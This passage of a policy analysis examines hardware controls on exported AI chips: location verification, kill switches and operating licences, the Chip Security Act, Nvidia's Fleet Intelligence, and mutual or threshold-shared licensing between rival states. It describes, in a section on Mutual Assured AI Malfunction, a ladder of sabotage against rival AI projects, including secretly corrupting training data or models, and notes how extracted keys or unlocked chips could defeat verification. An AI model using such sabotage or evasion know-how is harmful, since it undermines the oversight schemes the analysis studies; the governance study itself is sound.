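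Reber accepted that people use software to find or erase a lost phone, but in his view that is different because the phone's owner chooses and controls the software. He therefore objected both to the security risk and to somebody other than the owner holding the switch.

The security argument is strongest against a secret backdoor, which outsiders cannot examine. A licence system could be public, so engineers from several countries could check it for mistakes, but keys could still be stolen and chips could still be shut off by mistake. The objection about control applies equally to public and secret systems. Better engineering cannot remove it, because a verifier-held licence is meant to let the verifier stop another party's chips.

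Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the argument. It was trying to resume sales in China at the time, and a kill switch, or even a rumour of one, would have given Chinese customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

### Why a location check can be safer than a switch

Supporters of tracking reply that a location check does not require control over the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the response takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives the response within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in southern China, which is farther away.

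A smuggler can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can still fail if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another machine near the server could then answer in its place. The check reveals little beyond a rough distance, since the server does not need to see the owner's data or programs.

Researchers and campaigners have argued that the security objections to tracking are overstated. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available, and two people with direct knowledge said Google already tracked its own AI chips, according to the Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. TRT World cites security specialists who think a location check need not compromise the chip or its owner's confidentiality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund,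 which campaigns for compulsory tracking, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

Others object even to tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Any added software that communicates with the outside gives attackers another target. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design. A small program that only signs random numbers is easier to secure than one that also collects performance data or accepts commands.

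China's suspicion has a technical basis, even though a single location check is harmless. A location check and a licence renewal use nearly the same messages. When no valid answer arrives, tracking gives officials a reason to visit the site, whereas a licence stops the chip. The chip's firmware determines which happens, and Nvidia signs the firmware. If a purely firmware-based lock is feasible on existing chips, as Petrie thinks, a later update could turn a chip that reports its location into one that needs permission to run. An owner could refuse the update, but might then have to go without later security fixes.

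Nvidia has announced no plan to disable chips through firmware updates. But a foreign owner who accepts tracking has to consider who could change the firmware later. A promise never to disable chips would reassure that owner more if the hardware blocked such updates or the owner had to approve them.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that alarmed the Chinese regulator began as a response to smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a version a week later. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has very few people to follow chips through a long chain of foreign companies.

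Cotton's text required a location check on every covered chip before export. It also required the department to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the department then judged any of these measures appropriate, it would have had to make them compulsory within two years. The first version did not itself require a switch, but it could have led to one.

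*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the bill postponed intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. It also warned that badly designed rules could erode foreign customers' trust in American chips, and the industry's dominance depends on that trust.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology at global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it. The associations were reasonably concerned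 about reliability, since a check that works on a few prototypes may still produce many false alarms across millions of chips. Phasing in the requirements could have addressed both sides' concerns.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March by 42 votes to none, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. Its supporters at FDD Action (2026) described a new clause as ensuring that the required measures would not affect how chips function. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The two texts differ considerably:

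| | Senate text, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A location check on each exported chip | A reliable way to verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible location technique | On-site audits, attestations by approved companies, signals to a trusted server, or other methods |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
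| Disabling chips | Study of ways to change how smuggled chips work, with a possible later mandate | No instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Waiver if the rules harm American competitiveness | None | Yes, after notice to Congress |

Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area, so it combines tracking with disabling. The clause on kill switches and geofencing is weaker than some supporters suggest. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require measures that may hinder a chip's functioning, but it does not forbid the department from requiring them. A neighbouring clause preserves the department's other export-control powers. The courts would have to decide whether those powers allow it to make a switch compulsory, so the text gives foreign buyers no firm guarantee against one.

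The amendment also excludes chips inside the United States. Foreign owners would have to let American officials or approved companies account for their chips, while American owners would not have to give anyone abroad the same assurance. This is normal for an export control, but an agreement between rivals could hardly work that way, because each side would want to know where the other's chips were.

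The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee's version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. Companies would do most of the checking, while the bureau would write rules, process applications and report to Congress.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, approved its inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December. People familiar with the talks said that the Act and two related measures had changed little, but the negotiators had not yet released the final text. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century,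 still had to vote on the whole package.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's position on tracking had meanwhile changed. In spring 2025 the company publicly claimed that it could not track its products after sale. That December it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and allows the Commerce Department to audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

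The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about how advanced chips had reached China. The company said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

Fleet Intelligence is a limited tracking tool. It does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, as TechCrunch observed (quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*). A customer who plans to resell chips secretly can leave them out of the software, although an auditor who compares its records with the sales figures may notice the gap. On the day of the announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped a customer in Malaysia the servers with advanced Nvidia chips that were reportedly found in Shanghai. A tracking rule could have alerted officials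 when those servers went missing, but it could not have stopped them from running in Shanghai.

Nvidia may have moved in part because resisting was hurting the company. A Reuters report carried by The Standard suggests that the new requirement could help address some of the lawmakers' concerns, and describes Nvidia's openness to export limits as a notable shift for a company that had long resisted them. Its opposition to tracking was therefore negotiable. There is no similar sign that it has softened on kill switches, and the announcement gave neither Nvidia nor the government a way to disable a customer's chips.

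### Foster's plan for an operating licence

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was preparing a bill to regulate exported chips. It would have regulators write rules to track the chips and to prevent them from booting up without a proper licence under the export controls. Foster became a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which included tracking but did not require the boot lock.

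Foster returned to the second part in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. Infobae's detailed Spanish account of the interview points out that the Act would show where diverted chips were but would not let anyone turn them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before going online. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a Hebrew account of the same interview, describes an active licence as a condition of running the chip at all.

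Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the Act's tracking measures. Newsroom America gives his version of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. If his account is right, Nvidia, the industry's largest member, had fewer doubts about feasibility in private than the industry expressed in public. But this is one politician's recollection, and it concerns tracking, so it does not show that Nvidia thinks an operating licence is feasible or safe.

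Foster's licence would be a full switch, presumably held by the American government or by a manufacturer acting on its rules. It is unclear from the published accounts how long a licence would last, whether a chip could renew it offline, or what would happen to chips already abroad. These details would determine how much power the licence gave its holder. A single check when the first owner switches on the chip would do little to stop later smuggling, while monthly renewal would give Washington power over every foreign data centre that used the chips.

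The plan's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster's party won majorities in both chambers in that month's elections. But the revised Act suggests that Congress has so far been much more willing to support tracking chips than disabling them. Its drafters made clear that they were not ordering a kill switch, and the committee voted unanimously for the version that added protection for chips' functioning.

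If the bill became law, it would probably affect friendly and neutral countries more than China. Another measure in the defence package would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, so the legal foreign buyers of the best chips would be in places such as Europe, the Gulf and parts of Asia. Their governments would face much the same question Europeans asked about the F-35, and might also wonder whether a switch meant to stop smugglers could one day be used in a trade dispute.

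### What owners objected to

Across these cases, owners and sellers resisted disabling more firmly than tracking. Nvidia now requires tracking from some customers but still rejects kill switches. Congress kept the location measures and distanced itself from the switch. China is the main exception, because its regulator objected to both, perhaps on the assumption that one would lead to the other.

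Suspicion mattered even where nobody could show that a switch existed. Pakistani officials, Europeans worried about their aircraft and the Chinese regulator all had no public proof of a hidden function in American parts. A supplier's denial did little to help, because a supplier with a secret switch would also deny having one. Owners need a way to check for themselves, which may not exist for advanced chips.

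How owners responded to their suspicions depended heavily on their alternatives. Pakistan could develop its own locks, and China could direct customers to domestic chips, although these were less powerful. Denmark had no equivalent aircraft available and bought more F-35s. A buyer with few alternatives may accept a one-sided switch and then try to escape it, as the theory of hold-up predicts.

### Why a treaty might be different

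These cases are much weaker evidence about an agreement that both sides negotiate, because the owner received no comparable power in return in any of them. A buyer of the H20 would have gained nothing from a kill switch and might have lost the use of its chips, so even a buyer who largely trusted Washington had reason to object. A state that could limit a rival's AI programme by accepting the same limit on its own would have a benefit to weigh against that risk. The Chinese regulator's reaction to the H20 does not show how it would respond to that offer.

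Most of the disputes also concerned hidden functions or unstated dependence. The parties to a treaty would know about the switch and could negotiate limits on its use. Under Foster's proposal, a foreign owner would also know about the switch but would have no say in the rules or in later changes to them.

The public statements are hard to interpret because Nvidia was protecting its sales, China was promoting its own chip industry, and European politicians were speaking during a quarrel with Washington over Ukraine and Greenland. The cases also attracted attention because they were controversial. Buyers who quietly accepted dependence on a supplier, because the price was good or they expected no conflict, left much less of a record.

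A treaty would probably be harder, however. Most of the F-35's buyers are American allies, and many were still alarmed. Two rivals would begin with less trust, and their intelligence services and armed forces might depend on the chips. Even if each side held a switch, neither would know whether the hardware contained a second, secret one. The Soviet case, which went best, avoided this problem because each state built its own locks and kept its own codes. No government has yet offered a rival a switch over its own AI chips in exchange for one over the rival's.

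## Mutual control, where each side can switch off the other

Under mutual control, each side holds the licence switch for some of the other's chips. If state A stops signing licences for state B, B can stop signing for A. This arrangement is closer than a one-sided switch to what Williamson meant by credible commitments, because both states give a hostage, namely the chips that the other can switch off.

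Several writers on chip controls worry about leaving control to one side. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, count unilateral control among the serious pitfalls of enforcing agreements through hardware. The Oxford report on verification briefly suggests making control mutual. Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side being vulnerable to the other, so a switch in the verifier's hands need not be a weakness, and the report describes a similar arrangement between rivals, using licences, as plausible.

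In Aarne and Petrie's model, mutual control would reduce the verifier's temptation to defect. In the earlier example, a verifier with the only switch had a 90 per cent chance of winning a race that it started, so defection was worth 1.22 to it, against 1 for cooperation. If the other side could switch off the verifier's chips in return, that chance might fall to 55 per cent, and defection would be worth only 0.74. Both percentages are invented, and the lower one assumes that the two fleets are similar in size and that few chips lie outside the scheme.

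### A veto for the state that is behind

Aarne and Petrie propose a mutual veto to reduce the risk that states attack a rival that is pulling ahead in AI. A state with an early lead can use its AI systems to build better ones until its rivals have no hope of catching up, and rivals who see this coming may attack while they still can. To reassure them, the leader could offer a "balance of power guarantee", an assurance that no state will get too far ahead. This could take the form of caps on the computation used in training, a limit on the total number of chips, shared access to the leading models, a joint project or a mutual veto.

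In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run and much larger deployments of existing models. This veto would be harder to build because the hardware would have to recognise those runs and deployments.

Aarne and Petrie want the veto to give lagging states something to bargain with, and do not expect states to use it regularly. Suppose state A is a year ahead of state B and plans a training run that alarms B. With a veto, B can offer to keep signing licences if A postpones the run or gives B access to the finished model. A can refuse, but it then has to do without its licensed chips.

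A veto is more adaptable than a cap. A cap on training computation does not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and a state with more chips can run more AI systems to search for them. B can use a veto against whatever worries it, including methods nobody foresaw when the states signed the agreement.

That flexibility comes from discretion, which also allows abuse. Aarne and Petrie class operating licences as discretionary enforcement. They consider a region lock less open to abuse. A region-locked chip runs only if it is close enough to an authorised server, so the servers' owner has some say over where chips can run but cannot single out one device. Mutual control leaves each side's discretion intact and relies on fear of retaliation to restrain it.

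### Balance of power or sovereignty

The leading state gives up a great deal under any of these guarantees. Aarne and Petrie think it would much prefer to offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise that its AI work will not threaten other states' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. For example, it could promise not to build highly advanced missile defences while keeping most of the other benefits of its lead.

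The lagging state has good reason to doubt such a promise. It might be able to check for missile defences, but it would have to monitor the leader's whole research effort to rule out unforeseen weapons. By the time such a weapon appeared, the lagging state might be too far behind to bargain effectively. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that lagging states may press for a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

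Whether the leader should agree depends on what would happen if it refused. If it could race ahead without interference, it would give up a lot by accepting a veto and gain little. But if its rivals would respond by attacking its data centres, it might prefer a switch that stops the chips without destroying them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers already face the threat of such attacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They have reason to do so because a state that built a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could either lose control of it and endanger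 everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to other states.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the result disappoints. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, which helps to hide the sabotage.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
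4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre, although the authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. The attackers threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state probably could not shield its AI project from attack. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on states recognising that every such project is vulnerable, and does not require lengthy treaty negotiations.

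The authors still want states to maintain this balance deliberately. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable, and AI powers could agree not to fortify their data centres for the same reason. They could also make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

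Aarne and Petrie call their veto a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. A state that refuses licences acts openly and leaves the machines intact. But unlike sabotage, the veto needs an agreement and new hardware.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper argues is dangerously unstable. A licence switch avoids this problem because the lagging state does not have to break into anything. The leader can protect its data centres as well as it likes without weakening the switch, as long as it leaves the locks in place.

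*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison fails because a state that loses the AI race cannot strike back, whereas a state attacked with nuclear weapons can still destroy its attacker. The paper assumes that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, and keeps it under control, will dominate its rivals in every field. The objection is weaker against MAIM, which relies on stopping the project before it succeeds, but a rival must then discover the project, judge correctly that it is dangerous and act in time. A licence switch has the same weakness, because a large training run can start and finish under a single licence.

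MAIM also requires both sides to know where the limits are, and American policy has not yet settled them. *AI Security Priorities* calls the lack of a clear deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap. It recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to attacks on its AI infrastructure, but deliberately keep its public statements less specific than its internal policy. This ambiguity may deter thieves and saboteurs, but it makes it easier for a rival to misread a warning. The recommendation also treats sabotage as something to punish, whereas under MAIM states must accept that their projects remain open to it.

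Other critics doubt that the strategy would work or worry about its consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" and a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack.

The dispute matters for mutual control because a leader that is easy to sabotage is already vulnerable and loses relatively little by accepting a switch. If sabotage is hard, the lagging state needs the switch more, but the leader has less reason to grant it.

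### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Unlike a nuclear attack, which kills people and cannot be undone, a shut-off leaves the chips intact, and they restart when new licences arrive. A training run can resume from its last saved copy. If B stopped 200,000 of A's chips for three days by mistake, A would lose computing worth $28.8 million, and that might be the only loss. But some losses would be permanent, such as harm to patients when a hospital's systems fail, or a lead that A loses at a critical moment.

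The side that is shut off first can retaliate more easily than a state under nuclear attack, because it only has to stop signing for the attacker's chips. Bombing its signing centre would also cut off those signatures, so it would cause the retaliation that destroying an enemy's missiles prevents in a nuclear war. To escape retaliation, the attacker would first have to steal the keys or secretly unlock its own chips.

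*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays, and it can be adapted to chips. The prize must be worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike leaves the rival unable to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a cost that the attacker bears either way. With I set at 1, and invented values for the rest, the prize must exceed:

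| Chance of escaping retaliation | Severe retaliation, D = 100 | Milder retaliation, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 100 |
| 50% | 102 | 12 |
| 90% | 12 | 2.2 |

Losing chips does less harm than a nuclear strike, so a smaller gain is enough to justify shutting off the other side's chips first. An attacker that has secretly unlocked most of its own chips is also more likely to escape retaliation, so an even smaller gain would be enough.

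Reversibility therefore makes the threat both less harmful and easier to use. Nobody would expect a nuclear war over a missed inspection, but refusing 2 per cent of the licences is a believable response, and it follows Schelling's advice to divide a penalty into parts. States would also be tempted to use the switch in trade disputes, and small shut-offs could become normal. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use the veto, but this is less certain than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

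The order of renewals can also give a head start to the side that first refuses to renew. Suppose each side has 200,000 chips on 30-day licences. A waits until B has renewed all of A's licences and then refuses to renew any of B's. B's licences, if staggered, have 15 days left on average, so B has 3 million chip-days of computing left and A has 6 million. The difference is enough for ten training runs of 10^25 operations. The two sides could prevent this by exchanging licences in small batches. If each renewed the licences on a thirtieth of the other's chips every day, neither could get more than about 200,000 chip-days ahead by skipping its turn, which is too little for one such run.

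Another difference, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, is that nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and can schedule visits accordingly. The parties to a chip agreement could calculate how many chip-days a state would have after leaving, but no mature science exists for predicting what it could build with them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also argue that AI could do so much harm that punishment afterwards would be pointless, so the hardware should block forbidden work in advance. This is a serious objection to relying on the threat of a later shut-off. The narrower veto on new training runs would meet it, if engineers could make it work.

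### Building locks that both sides trust

Each side would depend on the locks in the other's chips and fear a hidden function in its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest using this rivalry by having each bloc design and make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make enclosures that its rival could not open.

They would not use this method for the processor that checks the licences, because its maker could plant a flaw and use it to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. Instead, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think that doubling the security cost, say from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, would not rule out the idea. But the weakness of the three-manufacturer design remains, and either bloc could presumably use its own processor to sabotage a chip, getting around any limits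 the agreement placed on refusing licences.

### Unequal fleets

The comparison with nuclear deterrence works best when both sides have about the same amount to lose. Suppose A has 1,000,000 licensed chips and B has 200,000, each worth $48 a day as before. If both sides stop signing and all the licences run out, A loses $48 million a day and B loses $9.6 million. Under the equal-split bargaining formula, A would concede half the difference, $19.2 million a day or about $7 billion a year, to keep its chips running.

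Aarne and Petrie want lagging states to have this kind of leverage, but A might refuse to join because of it. The two sides could remove B's advantage by licensing only 200,000 chips each. B would then be unable to switch off A's other 800,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about nine hours.

The table compares four arrangements:

| Chips under the other side's switch | A's daily loss | B's daily loss | A's daily concession | Chips left running after a mutual shut-off |
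|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips on both sides | $48 million | $9.6 million | $19.2 million | None |
| 200,000 on each side | $9.6 million | $9.6 million | None | A 800,000, B none |
| Half of each fleet | $24 million | $4.8 million | $9.6 million | A 500,000, B 100,000 |
| 400,000 of A's and all of B's | $19.2 million | $9.6 million | $4.8 million | A 600,000, B none |

If the two sides insist on equal losses, neither can license more chips than the smaller fleet contains. The more unequal the fleets are, the more chips this leaves outside the scheme.

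Equal dollar losses may not feel equal to B either. If each side licensed 200,000 chips, a mutual shut-off would take a fifth of A's computing power and all of B's. A might welcome that if it mainly wanted to win a race. Licensing half of each fleet would preserve A's five-to-one lead after a shut-off, but A would lose five times as much money as B. Which arrangement is fairer depends on whether the governments care more about income or relative power.

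B may also value each of its chips more highly, because a state with few chips is likely to use them for its most important work. If B's chips were worth $240 a day each, the two full fleets would be worth the same, and the states could license every chip without giving either an advantage. But B would have a reason to understate the value of its chips, and A would have a reason to overstate it.

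B could instead pledge something other than chips. To match A's loss under full licensing, it would have to put another $38.4 million a day at risk, and a deposit of about $1.15 billion would cover the first 30 days. A could also put its extra 800,000 chips under owner-held licensing, with B as the monitor. This would help B detect a forbidden run but would not raise A's exit cost.

### Raising the stakes gradually

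Neither side is likely to start by giving the other a switch for its whole fleet of chips. Asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which a state cannot tell whether a rival will keep its word. Small reciprocal steps, like the divided gifts in Schelling's example, would limit what each government risked at any one time.

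The states could begin with limited powers to slow each other's chips. B might be able to slow A's million chips by 1 per cent, and A to slow B's 200,000 by 5 per cent. Either cut would cost the affected state $480,000 a day. The states could then raise both limits together until B could slow A's chips by 20 per cent and A could stop B's completely. Each would then have $9.6 million a day at risk.

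This would not resolve the conflict between balance and coverage, because A would still keep four-fifths of its computing power. But the limit would apply to every chip, so A could not meet its obligation by licensing only its oldest ones. The agreement would also have to require uniform cuts across the fleet, because chips in a large training run often have to wait for one another's results, and B could delay an entire run by slowing a few well-chosen chips.

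The chips would need a fixed minimum speed that neither side could lower alone. If B could slow A's chips by only 1 per cent, they would have to keep running at 99 per cent of full speed when no licence arrived. That would include chips A had moved to a secret site, so the arrangement would lose much of its protection against missing chips until B could slow A's chips by much more.

The states could also license more chips in equal monthly steps. If each added 10,000 a month, each would reach 200,000 after 20 months. A state that went first in any month would put only another $480,000 a day at risk before it saw whether its rival followed. But this schedule builds trust slowly, and a breakthrough in AI could make the danger urgent before either side had much at stake.

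### Neutral data centres

Rivals could create a similar exit cost without special locks by putting some of their chips in a third country. The Oxford report describes data centres controlled by a neutral institution, either a third state or an international body. The owner and the verifier would both guard the site, and nothing could normally enter or leave unless both agreed. Ideally, the host state would not be strongly aligned with either side.

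An owner that left the agreement would lose the computing power of its chips abroad, because it could not take them home. This could work with existing chips, whereas a reliable licence lock still needs years of research. The owner and verifier could also check a model on neighbouring machines, so that neither the model nor the evidence would have to leave the building. States could increase the share of their chips abroad in lockstep, as with licences.

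The Oxford paper says that construction could plausibly begin at once, but that some of the security problems have no known robust, publicly available solutions. Letting a rival monitor the site makes these problems harder to solve. Each side might fear that an attack would expose its secrets, and so reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that can store data. Doing so would protect the secrets, but a false alarm could then cause a permanent loss, which a licence switch normally avoids.

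The host state could also stop the chips by cutting off the power or seizing the site. The Oxford paper argues that the host is unlikely to gain much diplomatic or military power from this, especially if several countries had such facilities. That is convincing for a small centre that only checks evidence, but less so for one with 200,000 chips, whose owner would lose $9.6 million for each day without power. If the chips were divided equally among four host states, each could interrupt only a quarter of the work.

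A neutral site should also discourage the upper steps of the MAIM ladder, because a state that bombed it would be attacking a third country as well as its rival's chips. But covert sabotage might become easier, because the rival's guards and inspectors would already be inside.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have announced nothing close to mutual control. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a new dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise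 differ little. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by or in November. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel would let either government warn the other promptly. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

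After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue.

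Neither government has announced verification as a topic. Sharing advice on testing models does not let one side check what the other has trained, and an incident warning depends on the sender's honesty. The channel could still help a future licensing agreement, because a state whose signing system failed would need to explain the missed renewals before its rival retaliated.

Policy on chips has become more confrontational. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That leaves little room for an international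 licensing body, although a deal between two governments might not count as one.

Military contacts have gone further. American and Chinese defence officials met in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters, and the two armed forces are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because members of the American administration disagree, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Mutual control would require far more of both governments than that memorandum does, since each would have to let the other shut down computers that its economy and perhaps its armed forces depend on.

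## Shared control by several key holders

Under mutual control, each side decides alone whether the other's chips run. Shared control prevents this by requiring several key holders to approve each chip's licence under a voting rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, six of which include some kind of switch. Four have kill switches and three have firmware-based licensing, with one having both. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, so it does not address whose signatures a chip should need.

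### Splitting the key

Let n be the number of key holders and k the number that must sign. In the simplest version, each holder has its own private key, and the chip stores the n matching public keys. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that approves firmware updates this way. The chip computes the update's hash, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures. A chip could check licences with much the same program.

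Threshold signing gets the same result with a single key that nobody holds in full. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of five holders has a different point elsewhere on the line as its share. Any two holders could work out the key, because two points determine a line. One holder could not, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Using a curve that takes three points to determine would raise the threshold to three. To sign, each participating holder uses its share to produce part of a signature, and enough parts to meet the threshold combine into one ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key.

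Splitting one key into shares suits a chip with a public key built into its circuits, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, because the chip has to check only one signature. The holders can replace their shares with new shares of the same key, for instance after a theft. But if enough former holders secretly kept their old shares, they could go on signing licences for as long as the chips lasted. If each holder has a separate key instead, an update can remove a holder from the chip's list, and anyone can see who signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did not sign something is harder, since it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains that party's key.

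With either method, most signing would have to be automatic, because the hypothetical owner's 600,000 licensed chips would need about 7 million renewals a year on 30-day licences. Officials could step in only when somebody objected. Anyone who hacked a holder's signing computer would gain that holder's vote, and the officials might not notice for some time.

### Issuing and blocking

If a licence needs signatures from k of n holders, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block one, because any fewer would leave at least k holders who can sign. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k when they discuss votes on new rules, which is one too few. With five holders and a threshold of three, two refusals still leave three holders who can sign, so blocking a licence takes three refusals.

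A higher threshold makes theft and misuse harder, but it also makes it easier to block licences or lose the power to issue them. With five holders:

| Signatures needed (also the keys a thief must steal) | Refusals that block a licence | Lost keys that licensing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

If every holder has to sign, losing or destroying one key ends all licensing, and every chip stops when its current licence runs out. If accidents destroy 1 per cent of keys each year, a system with five holders that needs all five signatures has a 4.9 per cent annual risk that licensing ends, compared with about one in 100,000 if any three signatures are enough. These figures assume that the accidents are independent, but an attacker in a war could destroy several keys at once.

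The remaining holders can also vote to replace a lost key, if the chips accept changes to their list of signers. If every holder must sign, they cannot replace it, because the change would need the missing signature.

### Two rivals and a neutral party

Suppose rival blocs A and B each hold *a* keys, and neutral parties hold *m* keys. The condition below follows from the voting rule and is not a result from the flexHEG studies.

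A will always sign licences for its own chips. If its a signatures were enough, A could leave the agreement and keep its chips running, so the threshold must satisfy k > a. A also needs protection from B. If B refuses to sign, A and the neutral parties can provide a + m signatures, so B cannot block a licence alone as long as k ≤ a + m. Together, these give

a < k ≤ a + m.

The same condition applies to B's chips. Without a neutral party, m is 0 and no threshold meets both requirements. For example, if each bloc has two keys and nobody else has any, a threshold of two lets each bloc license its own chips. A threshold of three or four lets each bloc stop the other's chips, which is mutual control again.

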